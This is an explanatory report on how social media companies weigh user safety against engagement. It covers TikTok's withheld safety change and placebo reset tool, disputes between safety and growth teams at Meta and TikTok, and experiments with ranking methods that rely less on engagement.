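Other documents in the Kentucky case suggest why TikTok was reluctant to give up minutes. In a 2021 presentation, the company said it was in an "arms race for attention". It also estimated that 95% of American smartphone users under 17 opened the app at least once a month, and an employee concluded that it had "hit a ceiling among young users". Like Meta, it could then grow mainly by taking more of each user's time.

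### TikTok's holdout

The best-documented holdout for a safety change comes from TikTok. In 2021 the company changed its recommender so that it would stop showing people one video after another on subjects such as sadness, loneliness and extreme dieting. Most of these videos break no rule, and a single one may do no harm, so TikTok aimed to break up the clusters. It announced that December that it was testing ways to do this.

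TikTok kept 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, on the old version without announcing it. This holdout lasted for up to a year and became public in August 2026, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported on a confidential 14-page review that TikTok had written in March 2023. TikTok had turned the review over in litigation, and a court had sealed it.

TikTok wrote the review after Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety on the app. The review concerned Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok had randomly selected his account for the holdout on January 25 of that year, according to *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026). The company wrote that the measures against clusters "did not take effect on this user by design". Staff explained the decision to leave some users without these measures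 as "a delicate balance" between keeping people safe and being able to measure how the change affected the number of daily users.

TikTok's reviewers looked at the 7,563 videos that Nasca saw in the last two weeks of his life, an average of 540 a day. According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users*, they found that about 73% of the videos had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but didn't break TikTok's rules, and almost 10% did break them. Reddick's *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (2026) specifies that the broken rules were those against normalizing suicide or self-harm.

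The 73% is the kind of material the change was meant to space out. The other 10%, roughly 750 videos, shouldn't have been on the app for anyone, so being in the holdout can't fully explain why he saw them. The published findings don't compare his feed with the feeds of similar users who had the change, so we can't tell how different his would have been with it. We also can't know whether a different feed would have saved him, since suicide rarely has a single cause.

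Reports of the test also differ on how TikTok treated the holdout group. Carville writes that TikTok switched the safeguard off for that group, while The Next Web describes the group as staying on the old version. So it is unclear whether TikTok took away a protection that Nasca's account had before January 25 or delayed giving him one.

The reviewers recommended keeping the holdout below 1% of users and ending it after seven days. They noted that even 1% would leave at least 1.8 million Americans without the change. Over a week, that would be 12.6 million days of unprotected use, compared with as many as 5.5 billion for 15 million people over a year, so the recommendations would have cut the total by more than 99%.

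### TikTok's reply and the senators' questions

TikTok has said the test was routine and that it has since refined its methods. A spokesperson told Businessweek, "Our hearts break for any family that experienced a tragic loss." The spokesperson also said the company was deeply committed to users' safety and invested heavily in detecting and removing harmful videos.

A former TikTok safety team leader who worked there at the time hadn't known about the test. He told Bloomberg that A/B tests are common in the industry but that this one was flawed, because the holdout was too large and should have excluded minors and content such as videos about suicide. The Next Web reported that TikTok didn't respond directly to those points.

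On August 19, 2026, senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal sent 13 questions to the heads of TikTok and its American spinoff, in a letter that the U.S. Senate (2026) has published. They accepted that testing whether a feature works is common practice. Their objection was that TikTok had been "trying to put the price tag on safety", and had included children. Among other things, they asked:

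- which measures of use and revenue TikTok had tracked
- how many minors were in each group, and whether the company had considered leaving them out
- whether it had assessed the risks beforehand
- how well the change had worked
- whether TikTok had ever dropped or altered a safety feature because of its effect on engagement
- whether it was still running tests of this kind on minors

The senators gave TikTok until September 1 to reply. The next day, *Blumenthal questions TikTok about safety features* (Roman, 2026) reported that Blumenthal was demanding answers. No reply appears to have become public since.

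In a court filing in New York's lawsuit against it, TikTok confirmed that in some tests part of its traffic "continued to receive the original experience", but denied that this made the app less safe for those users (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*). The denial is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the change. If the change reduced exposure to harmful clusters of content, people without it were less safe than people with it. TikTok could consistently say that nobody knew whether the change would work when the test began, but that argument becomes less convincing with each month of results.

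### Testing the case for holdouts

There is a good argument for holdouts in general. Without one, TikTok couldn't have told whether harmful clusters became rarer because of its change or because people were posting different videos that month. Protections can also backfire. In the study described earlier, hiding toxic posts from people's feeds increased their symptoms of anxiety and depression, and the researchers learned this only because they had a comparison group.

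Public anger at tests can also make platforms less safe, because a company that fears a scandal over its holdout groups could avoid one by launching fewer protections. TikTok withheld a protection from a holdout group of 10% of its American users for up to a year. Instagram left teenagers' accounts public by default for longer than that after its researchers recommended otherwise, in effect withholding the protection from all of them. Few people would call Instagram's delay an experiment, since no group got the safer version.

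Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* calls it odd that TikTok gave the change to 90% of users, because Google tries new features on small groups first. The split is less odd for a holdout, which comes after the small trials. The post also asks whether TikTok would have withdrawn the safer feed if daily use had fallen. If so, the holdout also put at risk the protection of the 90% who had the safer feed.

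None of this explains why the group had to be so large. The uncertainty in a comparison between two groups depends on their sizes:

standard error = σ / √(N × c × (1 − c))

Here N is the total number of users, c is the share in the holdout, and σ (sigma) measures how much users differ. Cutting c from 10% to 1% exposes a tenth as many people but makes the standard error only about three times larger.

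To see what that means in practice, take 150 million users. Assume that the standard deviation of time spent equals its average, and that harmful views are much more uneven, with a standard deviation ten times their average. These assumptions are invented but not extreme. The 95% margins of error, as a share of the average, are then:

| Holdout | People without the change | Margin for time spent | Margin for harmful views |
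|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 million | ±0.05% | ±0.5% |
| 1% | 1.5 million | ±0.16% | ±1.6% |
| 0.1% | 150,000 | ±0.5% | ±5% |

If a change cuts harmful views by 20%, a holdout of 150,000 people who don't get the change is easily enough to detect the effect. A company needs 15 million only if it wants to detect a drop in time spent as small as 0.1%. Engineers can reduce the margins of error by comparing each person's use during the test with their use before it, so the holdout could be even smaller. A larger holdout helps if the company wants to study a small set of vulnerable users separately, but it should be most reluctant to leave those users without protection.

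In a seven-day test, a company can see whether people are getting fewer harmful clusters, but it can't measure lasting effects on use. It could study those in a longer test with a small group of adults who have agreed to take part.

Leaving out minors would also reduce precision only a little. In July 2020 TikTok classed more than a third of its daily American users as 14 or younger, according to State of Hawai‘i. If a third of all users were minors, excluding them would make the estimates about 22% less precise. But results for adults may not apply to teenagers, whom the change was largely supposed to help. TikTok could have studied that with test accounts. Its employees had already used them to see how quickly the feed filled with distressing videos, and in one case it took 20 minutes, as Allyn and colleagues reported. Running the same accounts on both versions of the feed would have shown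 the difference without involving a child.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they withhold a promising treatment from a control group. An ethics committee checks beforehand that doctors really don't know whether the treatment works and that participants have consented, and trials with serious risks often have a separate board that can stop them early. A committee like that at TikTok could have excluded minors, capped the group at 1%, and ended the test once the benefit was clear. (Some lawmakers and researchers want companies to disclose such experiments as well.)

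### Placebo buttons

The tests alleged in New York's lawsuit against TikTok are harder to defend. TikTok's Algo Refresh tool resets recommendations for people who want to escape what their feed has been showing them. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that, according to the state, thousands of users who turned on the tool in 2023, including teenagers and children, got a version that did nothing. TikTok allegedly compared them with people who had the working version to measure the effect on time spent and advertising revenue.

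According to New York's lawsuit, a TikTok product manager for digital wellbeing objected to the placebo group in an internal chat. The manager wrote that the tool was about transparency and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that". TikTok broadly denies New York's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to understand how they work in the real world.

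A placebo helps isolate the effect of the reset, because people who press the button may be about to change their habits anyway, which would skew a comparison with everyone else. But unlike the people in the earlier holdout, these users had noticed a problem with their feed and tried to fix it. A teenager who believed the reset had worked had less reason to try something else, such as blocking accounts or telling a parent. TikTok could have avoided the deception by telling a random half of these users that their reset would take effect in a few days, and comparing the two halves until it did.

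## Who decides when safety and growth teams disagree

A test can measure how much a new protection would reduce engagement, but someone still has to decide whether to release it. At a large platform, that person usually has targets to meet, and the decision can depend on what those targets are.

### Separate teams, separate targets

A platform's growth and product teams try to get more people to use a feature such as Reels, and for longer. Its safety teams, also called integrity, wellbeing or trust and safety teams, try to reduce the harm that comes with it. Christin, Bernstein and colleagues (2024), in *Internal Fractures*, analysed Meta's public materials and identified three competing aims: engagement, public debate and users' wellbeing. They argue that trade-offs between these aims often cause conflict between the teams responsible for each aim.

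Competition affects these decisions through the targets companies set. Mark Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles that time spent is one of the few ways companies can measure their progress against competitors, according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. Adam Mosseri said in a 2022 performance review that his main goal was to keep Instagram culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens".

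Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in August 2026 at a trial that four states had brought against the company in Oakland, California. He said that performance reviews and pay for people who worked on the parts of the apps that users see depended mostly on user numbers and time spent. "In that context, safety was an afterthought," he told the jury, according to *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (Ortutay, 2026).

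Competition can lead an engineer to put growth first even if the engineer isn't thinking about rivals. Suppose Meta is losing time to TikTok and asks the Reels team to raise time spent by 5% in six months. A safety feature that reduces time spent by 0.5% would cancel a tenth of the target gain, and an engineer who opposes the feature for that reason may not know why the target is 5%. But a company with no rivals would also set targets for time spent, so such a target doesn't show that competition is to blame.

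Targets can even work against the company's own interests. A 2023 Instagram presentation reported that 56% of the teenagers surveyed found it difficult to manage their time on social media. Those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted these figures in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). If the interference caused the deletions, helping these teenagers to stop scrolling might keep them as users. But a team with a target for minutes spent on the app this half-year would lose some of those minutes immediately, and the benefit might come later and count towards another team's target.

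Suppose a protection costs the Reels team 4 in lost engagement but saves the rest of Meta 10 by preventing deletions, complaints and lawsuits, so that Meta would gain 6 overall by releasing it. If the Reels team decides, and its bonuses depend only on engagement, it will refuse. In the earlier games, each platform chose whatever earned it the most, but a company organised like this can turn down a safer feed that would earn it more.

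### The right to say no

Former Meta researcher Matt Motyl told the BBC that safety staff needed the Reels teams' agreement to introduce a feature that would make Reels safer. He called this a "power imbalance". He said the Reels staff had "incentives to not let those products launch" because toxic material gets more engagement (MyJoyOnline).

Such a rule can make sense, because the team that runs a product has to fix it when it breaks, and few products would work well if any other team could change them at will. The outcome of a disagreement then depends largely on who settles it. If the safety team appeals to a manager whose own goal is to increase time spent, it will probably lose again. The BBC's report gives no example of a feature that the Reels team blocked, and it doesn't explain how appeals worked.

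George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental wellbeing team in 2022 and 2023, testified before an Oakland jury about one such disagreement, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*. His team wanted "take a break", a prompt that appears after someone has scrolled for a while, to be on by default for younger teenagers, because people are much more likely to use a setting that is already on. The team didn't get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, referring to how long and how often people use Meta's products. He also testified that he had heard the team existed mainly to protect Meta in upcoming lawsuits.

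At the same trial, Mosseri objected to the states' focus on one feature. He said that Instagram launches many features for different aspects of safety and tries to improve them over time. Meta made the prompt the default for teenagers after it launched separate teen accounts in 2024. By then 29 states had sued the company over child safety and privacy. The lawsuits may have changed its view of the trade-off, though it could have had other reasons.

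Judge Gonzalez Rogers cited an internal document suggesting that tools like this one served as "proof points" but weren't effective at changing behaviour. The document and Volichenko's testimony can both be right if the prompt did little because hardly anyone had turned it on. Otherwise they seem to conflict, since a tool that doesn't change behaviour shouldn't threaten anyone's metrics. Béjar compared the prompt to an airbag that drivers have to switch on every time they get into the car.

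A safety team may have to keep defending its change even after it is approved. An essay published by Progressive Hub describes product development as hill-climbing, in which a company tries many small changes and keeps those that raise its chosen measure. Once the company is near the top, almost any safety change lowers that measure, and every other team can improve its own numbers by reversing it. Suppose a penalty for harmful posts reduces time spent by 0.3%. A year later, another team tests a feed without the penalty and reports a 0.3% gain. If nobody checks views of harmful posts in the second test, removing the penalty looks like a success.

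If time spent changes smoothly with a feed's settings, small changes from the settings that maximize it reduce it very little. As a compromise, a company could let its safety team reduce time spent by up to, say, 0.5% a year without anyone else's consent. Executives would still have to set that limit, but they would do so once a year instead of making a decision every time a safety feature threatened someone's target.

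### The engine and the brakes at TikTok

Ruofan Ding, a machine-learning engineer on TikTok's recommender from 2020 to 2024, told the BBC that the engineers paid little attention to what posts contained: "To us, all the content is just an ID, a different number." They relied on safety teams to remove harmful posts before the recommender could promote them. Ding compared this to building a car, where the engine team expects the brake team to do a good job.

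Engineers who build recommendation systems normally treat posts as ID numbers, so borderline content can spread without either team acting on it. The safety team may leave it up because it breaks no rule, and the engineers don't look at it. Most of the distressing videos that TikTok's reviewers found in Chase Nasca's feed were borderline content.

Ding said that TikTok tried to improve its algorithm almost every week to gain market share, and that he began to see more borderline or otherwise problematic posts. These posts appeared only after someone had been browsing for a while, so a reviewer who checked only the first few videos on a new account would have missed them. With such frequent updates, a safety team also has to keep rechecking a system that other people are changing. In Ding's account, competition could make the feed less safe without anyone intending it, while "Tim", the anonymous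 Meta engineer, described a deliberate decision to allow more borderline content.

A member of TikTok's trust and safety staff, whom the BBC calls Nick, spoke to the BBC over several months in 2025 and showed its reporters the dashboard his team used to handle complaints. Some cases involving politicians had a higher priority than reports of serious harm to teenagers. A case in which somebody had mocked a political figure by comparing them to a chicken ranked above those of a 17-year-old in France who reported cyberbullying and impersonation, and a 16-year-old in Iraq who said an account was sharing sexual images that were supposedly of her.

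Nick's team at TikTok asked to put young people's cases first but was told to keep the existing ranking. Nick thought the company cared more about a "strong relationship" with politicians, who could regulate or ban the app, than about children's safety. He also blamed staff cuts and the replacement of some moderators with AI. Neither explanation has much to do with winning users from Instagram. A ban would hurt TikTok's business, but a company with no competitors would fear one just as much.

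TikTok replied that this "fundamentally misrepresents" how its moderation works. It said dedicated teams handle child safety cases in parallel, so special treatment for other issues doesn't push those cases down the queue. If that's right, we can't infer from the low priority on Nick's screen how long the girl in Iraq waited, because another team may already have been handling her complaint. The BBC published the priority labels but no response times, which would be the better test.

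Other TikTok employees raised concerns about the recommender itself. RNZ (2025) reported on a video, unsealed in North Carolina's lawsuit, in which current and former staff worried that the algorithm could hurt young users' mental health. OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) quotes an unnamed TikTok executive who said that the algorithm's power keeps children from "sleep, and eating, and moving around the room". Awareness of the problem therefore extended beyond junior safety staff. These records are weaker evidence about how TikTok made decisions because they don't identify a rejected proposal or who rejected it.

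### Béjar's surveys and warnings

Béjar worked at Facebook from 2009 to 2015. He returned as a contractor in 2019, after his 14-year-old daughter joined Instagram and strangers began sending her requests for sex (The Irish Times, 2026). He worked on wellbeing until 2021.

Much of Béjar's case against Meta rests on users' own reports of what happens to them. In a New Mexico trial, he presented Instagram's 2021 BEEF survey, which covered nearly 238,000 users. According to Particle.news' *Meta Presses Key Witness Over Teen Harm Research*, about a third of 13- to 15-year-olds had witnessed bullying, one in ten had experienced it, and one in five had seen sexual images.

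Numbers like these can be true even when prevalence is very low. If 0.05% of posts contain bullying, spread evenly, and each teenager sees 100 posts a day, about 30% of teenagers will see at least one such post in a week (1 − 0.9995⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30). A team with a prevalence target could therefore report that 99.95% of posts were free of bullying when a team with a target for teenagers' experiences would still have much to fix. Feed prevalence also excludes private messages, which many strangers use to approach children.

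Béjar has testified that he personally warned Zuckerberg that Instagram was seriously harming children, according to *The Tech Oversight Project's Verdict Watch*, a campaign group's newsletter. In Oakland he said that executives knew about the problems but were in no hurry to solve them, as Wilkins (2026), in *Whistleblower Says Mark Zuckerberg Is Only Pretending to Care About Child Safety*, recounts. He blamed the culture that Zuckerberg had created, which he said made it "practically impossible to deliver features that addressed the wellbeing and safety issues". That quotation comes from The Next Web's *Meta’s first witness told a jury the problem was Mark Zuckerberg’s culture*. (Despite the headline, Béjar was a witness for the states.)

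Béjar also said he had found tens of thousands of children under 13 on Instagram, which doesn't allow them, but that Meta had "no goals, no metrics" for checking the ages of users it suspected were too young. Judge Gonzalez Rogers's order lists several ways Meta has to find such children, including reviewing reports from users and linking accounts that belong to a child the company has already identified. But a company can have these tools without rewarding anyone for the number of children found.

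Meta's lawyer Paul Schmidt told the jury that the company had been alert to the risks teenagers face, had worked on them, and hadn't misled the public. Another Meta lawyer, Brian Stekloff, asked Béjar whether he or his teams had solved any of the harms he described. The question is reasonable, because if nobody knows how to stop teenagers bullying each other, approval rights aren't the reason it continues. But Meta's staff had proposed private accounts for teenagers and a break prompt that is on by default, and Meta later adopted both, so at least two of the proposed protections were clearly feasible.

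Meta's lawyers have also disputed the survey's credibility, and during four days of testimony in Tennessee they questioned Béjar's motives for becoming a whistleblower (Swift, 2026, *Former Meta executive wraps crucial testimony in Tennessee addictive design trial*). Before the Oakland trial, they tried to stop him from testifying, arguing that he had used auto-deleting messaging apps to discuss the case with other former employees. The judge let him testify, but if he did use such apps, it's harder to check whether these witnesses influenced one another.

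### Weighing the accounts

The public can't watch these decisions, so it depends heavily on insiders, as the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom argues in *Do not prioritize profit over the health of TikTok and Instagram users* (2026). The insiders who speak up aren't a random sample, because someone on a safety team whose proposals usually succeed has little reason to call a reporter. Repeated testimony from one person can also make the evidence look broader than it is. Béjar, for example, has been a "star witness" in three trials against Meta, according to *Bejar can testify in Meta trial, US judge says* (Swift, 2026).

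Plaintiffs choose the most damaging lines from a very large number of documents. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026), a witness quoted a Meta employee as writing that "child safety is an explicit non-goal". In software planning, a non-goal is often just something a team has left out of a particular plan, so the line may not be an admission that Meta didn't care. The employee may have meant that another team was responsible for child safety, or that nobody was, and we would need the surrounding document to know. The same caution applies to a plaintiffs' brief, reported by KGUN 9, in which Meta staff described an "ongoing trend of not prioritizing safety".

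The judge's pretrial rulings have not settled the facts either. Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the states' case in Meta's favour without a trial and found "numerous disputes of fact", but at that stage she had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the states.

Documents that employees wrote at the time are better evidence than memories, because employees mostly wrote them to inform colleagues, not to win a lawsuit. But they vary in quality, and the survey behind the 2023 presentation is stronger evidence than a chat in which someone calls Instagram a drug. Testimony that goes against the speaker's interests is also persuasive. Zuckerberg agreed in a deposition that Meta knew "problematic use" was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users, which is hard to dismiss as a disgruntled employee's opinion.

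The documents also come from several companies, but almost all the evidence about approval rights comes from Meta. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a case brought by a Kentucky school district, cites Snap's finding that new friendships at the start of the school year gave it "a tailwind for engagement". It also cites YouTube's interest in getting teachers to assign videos as homework. Both companies wanted students' attention, but these examples don't show what happened when their safety staff objected.

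### What the insiders blame

| Person | Company | Main cause given | Form of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tim | Meta | Losing to TikTok; the falling share price | Anonymous interview |
| Matt Motyl | Meta | The rush to match TikTok; the Reels team's incentives | Interview and internal documents |
| Brandon Silverman | Meta | Zuckerberg's fear of competitors; growing defensiveness | Interview |
| Ruofan Ding | TikTok | Weekly changes to gain market share | Interview |
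| Nick | TikTok | Relations with politicians; staff cuts | Anonymous interview; BBC saw the dashboard |
| George Volichenko | Meta | Expected loss of use | Sworn testimony |
| Arturo Béjar | Meta | Profit, pay and company culture | Sworn testimony |

The four people who blame competition all did so in interviews. Volichenko and Béjar, who testified under oath and faced Meta's lawyers, described a company that put use and profit first, which it might have done even without rivals. Silverman also described some indifference. He said Meta's leaders were "genuinely introspective" about toxic content for a time, but later took the attitude that they weren't responsible for all of society's polarisation.

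The difference may partly reflect where people worked. Someone on a wellbeing team learns that a proposal would reduce engagement too much, but not necessarily why executives care so much about engagement that year. Zuckerberg's testimony about measuring progress against competitors helps explain that, since he set the priorities. It still doesn't show how much of the pressure came from rivals. If TikTok disappeared, the Reels team might get an easier engagement target, but it would still have one and, if Motyl is right, the power to block a safety feature that threatened it.

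## Ranking methods that rely less on engagement

A growth team has little reason to block a safety feature that doesn't reduce engagement. If better ranking made feeds safer without reducing engagement, even a company losing users to TikTok could adopt it.

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected what staff from seven large platforms had learned about such methods, along with the public evidence. Most of the methods change the scoring formula. Two of them add a term:

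score = Σ (wₐ × pₐ) + u × s + v × q − λ × h

Here s is the answer the viewer would probably give to a survey question about the post, q is a rating of the post's quality, and u and v are the weights on s and q.

### Surveys and quality labels

People don't always want more of what they engage with, as Milli and colleagues found on Twitter. A platform can therefore ask a small random sample of viewers a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer.

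In the earlier example, with comments weighted at 5 and no penalty, the roof jump video outscores the tyre repair video by 0.53 to 0.40. If there is a 60% chance that the viewer would call the repair video worth their time, and a 30% chance for the roof jump, a survey weight of 0.5 adds 0.30 to the repair video's score and 0.15 to the roof jump's. The repair video then leads by 0.70 to 0.68.

The predictions are rough. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Even rough predictions can help, though. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that ranking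 by predicted survey answers raised both watch time and stated satisfaction in a seven-day test on a short-video platform. But a week is too short to rule out a novelty effect, and none of the reported measures cover harm.

Survey answers also depend on the wording. Asking whether a post angers the viewer gets different answers from asking whether it would anger other people. A company can try different questions until the answers justify a demotion it already wanted, so surveys don't always give users as much say as they appear to.

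A quality label gives a post the same rating for every viewer. Paid reviewers or software trained on their decisions may assign it. YouTube has used labels for sensational tabloid-style videos, and LinkedIn has favoured posts that share "knowledge and advice". A quality label can't account for the fact that a diet video may be more harmful to someone with an eating disorder than to most viewers.

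### A penalty that grows near the rule line

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they disliked the posts. He proposed showing a post to fewer people the closer it came to breaking the rules.

The penalty for posts that come close to breaking the rules has to grow faster than their engagement does. In an invented example, a post's nearness to breaking the rules runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (against the rules), and its engagement score is 1 plus the square of its nearness. If a platform subtracts a flat 0.5 from every post at 0.8 or above, the final score still rises from 1.14 at 0.8 to 1.5 at 1, while a harmless post scores 1. If it instead subtracts twice the square of the nearness, the final score falls steadily from 1 for a harmless post to 0 for one that breaks the rules.

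| Nearness to the line | Engagement | Score with flat penalty | Score with growing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.79 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 1.81 | 1.31 | 0.19 |

Creators do best just below 0.8 under the flat penalty, so it only changes the limit they have reason to approach. The growing penalty removes the gain from approaching the limit.

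This method gives up some engagement by design, because it removes the extra reach that provocative posts would have received. It is also easy to weaken quietly. If the anonymous Meta engineer's account is right, managers weakened it when they told his team to let more borderline content through.

### Approval from opposed groups

Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans like one post, while 45% of each like another. The first post wins on average approval, by 50% to 45%. If the platform instead ranks each post by its approval in the group that likes it less, the second wins by 45% to 10%. Researchers call this bridging-based ranking.

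An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality than those popular with one side. Twitter used a similar principle to choose which user-written fact-checks to display.

Bridging can reduce the spread of harmful content only when the groups being compared respond to it differently. Democrats and Republicans might equally enjoy a video of someone jumping off a roof, and a video that encourages extreme dieting may not divide them either.

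### Feeds that users choose

A platform can also let people adjust their own ranking or switch personalisation off. Some laws require large platforms to offer a feed that isn't personalised. The usual alternative is a newest-first feed, which in effect sets all the ranking weights to zero.

Newest-first feeds reduce the time people spend on platforms. When researchers moved people to them in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months, according to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. The share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The normal feeds used quality labels and penalties as well as engagement predictions, so switching off the ranking also removed some protections. A newest-first feed that kept the penalties might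 do better.

Few people change their settings. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of users, at most, use any ranking control other than following accounts. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden. An optional safer feed therefore protects few people, which is the main reason a company gives up little by offering one.

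Controls can still help people who never use them. Facebook trained a model on clicks of the small X that hides a post, then used the model to predict what other users would dislike. The prevalence of viral inflammatory posts fell by 8–10%, and people rated their feeds as more worth their time.

AI may give people finer choices about how their feeds are ranked. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool that lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Workshop participants thought an AI assistant could take requests in plain language, but doubted that people who don't click a button would write out a request.

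### Experiments on real feeds

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested demotion on X without the company's help. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 people installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved posts expressing at least four of these attitudes far down the feed.

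After three days with a normal feed and seven with the new one, people saw 91% fewer of these posts than a control group. They rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, which the researchers compare to undoing three years of rising hostility in the US. A separate group that saw more of the posts became 2.5 degrees colder. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

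The early version of the paper found no significant effect on use, though the differences pointed towards less use. But the version that Science published in 2025 found that people with the cleaner feed spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder, although ScienceBlog reported that they engaged slightly more often with the posts they did see. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) suggests that users could eventually run such tools themselves. The company could then no longer veto the tools, but they would reach only the people who chose to use them.

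*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, six-month experiment that changed feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The researchers randomly gave 9,386 American users either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. They measured polarization by asking users how they felt about each party and whether they would befriend its supporters.

| Change to the feeds | Effect on polarization |
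|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts | Not significant |
| Raise constructive posts and lower toxic ones | −0.042 SD |
| Replace political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Replace political posts with ones that both parties would value | Not significant |
| Add news from 95 credible and politically varied outlets | −0.044 SD |

All five estimates were negative, averaging −0.027 SD. The effect is very small, though creators had no reason to adapt and the extension couldn't change feeds on phones. Wellbeing, knowledge of the news and support for political violence didn't detectably change. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly because of the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes. Ranking toxic posts lower reduced polarization without significantly worsening people's experiences, which makes it the most promising of the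 five.

On average across the five alternative ranking methods, people spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could become better for society without losing business. The increase on X supports this conclusion, because it suggests that X's own ranking wasn't getting all the engagement it could. But the experiment changed all three feeds at the same time, so some of the extra time on X may have come from Facebook and Reddit.

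Facebook's loss of 22 seconds a day is also larger than it sounds. In the earlier experiment that hid toxic posts, people used Facebook in their browsers for about 14 minutes a day. If these participants were similar, the loss is 2% to 3% of their time, and companies argue over changes of hundredths of a percent.

A third experiment ran for eight weeks on Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X. It compared an engagement-based feed with a newest-first feed and one that gave politically extreme users less prominence to better represent the whole conversation (Kellogg Insight, *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?*, 2026). Both alternatives showed people less toxic political content and still gave them a positive experience, according to Northwestern University (2026). But participants had agreed to use Bluesky for the study, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether these feeds would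 make people leave.

### Changing what creators gain

A platform can also influence what people post by changing how it pays them. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an audience with many sports fans and a few people who like travel. If creators are paid per view, they may all post about sports. The paper proves that if creators are instead paid in proportion to viewers' satisfaction, and viewers have enough posts to choose from, viewers lose only a limited share of the possible satisfaction because of competition between creators. But the model treats engagement as satisfaction, so this scheme would pay more for an insult than for a good joke if the insult got more engagement.

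Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, propose paying creators more for reaching people whom the platform serves badly, which gives creators a reason to make content for them. Each group of viewers has a weight, which the platform regularly multiplies by e^(−α × satisfaction), where α sets the speed of adjustment. With α at 0.5, the weight of a group with a satisfaction of 0.2 rises 22% relative to that of a group with 0.6 at each update.

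The team tested a version of this for three weeks on a large short-video platform. The test changed who saw creators' new videos but not what creators were paid. Normally, a viewer could be shown only the 1% of new videos that suited them best. For the worst-served groups, the researchers widened this to as much as the top 90%. They paired 3% of creators with 3% of users and kept them separate from everyone else, so that these creators would get feedback only from viewers with the new system. A second set of the same size kept the old system.

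Likes per view rose by 1.13%, and the number of topics each person watched rose by 0.71%. Popular creators were 0.2% less active than the comparison group in the first week and 0.48% more active by the third, which suggests that creators respond to changes in their audience. Better matching alone could explain the extra likes, however. The researchers measured "satisfaction" by likes and didn't measure harm, so the trial doesn't show that the feed became safer. A platform could use the same method to reward safer videos, but it would need to add a measure of safety to the formula.

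### Do early losses turn into gains?

Several companies have found that a better feed costs them use at first and increases it later.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a holdout group after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality labels from a test group's ranking | Activity up after one month, including about 0.4% more posts viewed | Activity down after two years |
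| Facebook sends a test group only the most relevant notifications | Time spent down | Time spent up after a year |

These cases might be exceptions that became known because they were surprising. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who mostly agreed that such reversals are rare. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft's researchers said they couldn't find any test in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

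However, the experts named content quality as one of the few areas where reversals are more common, and most of the methods here change content quality. Two months would also have been too short to establish the reversals at YouTube and Facebook. And companies tend to stop a test early if the first results are very bad, so they may abandon a safety change that would have recovered from a large initial loss.

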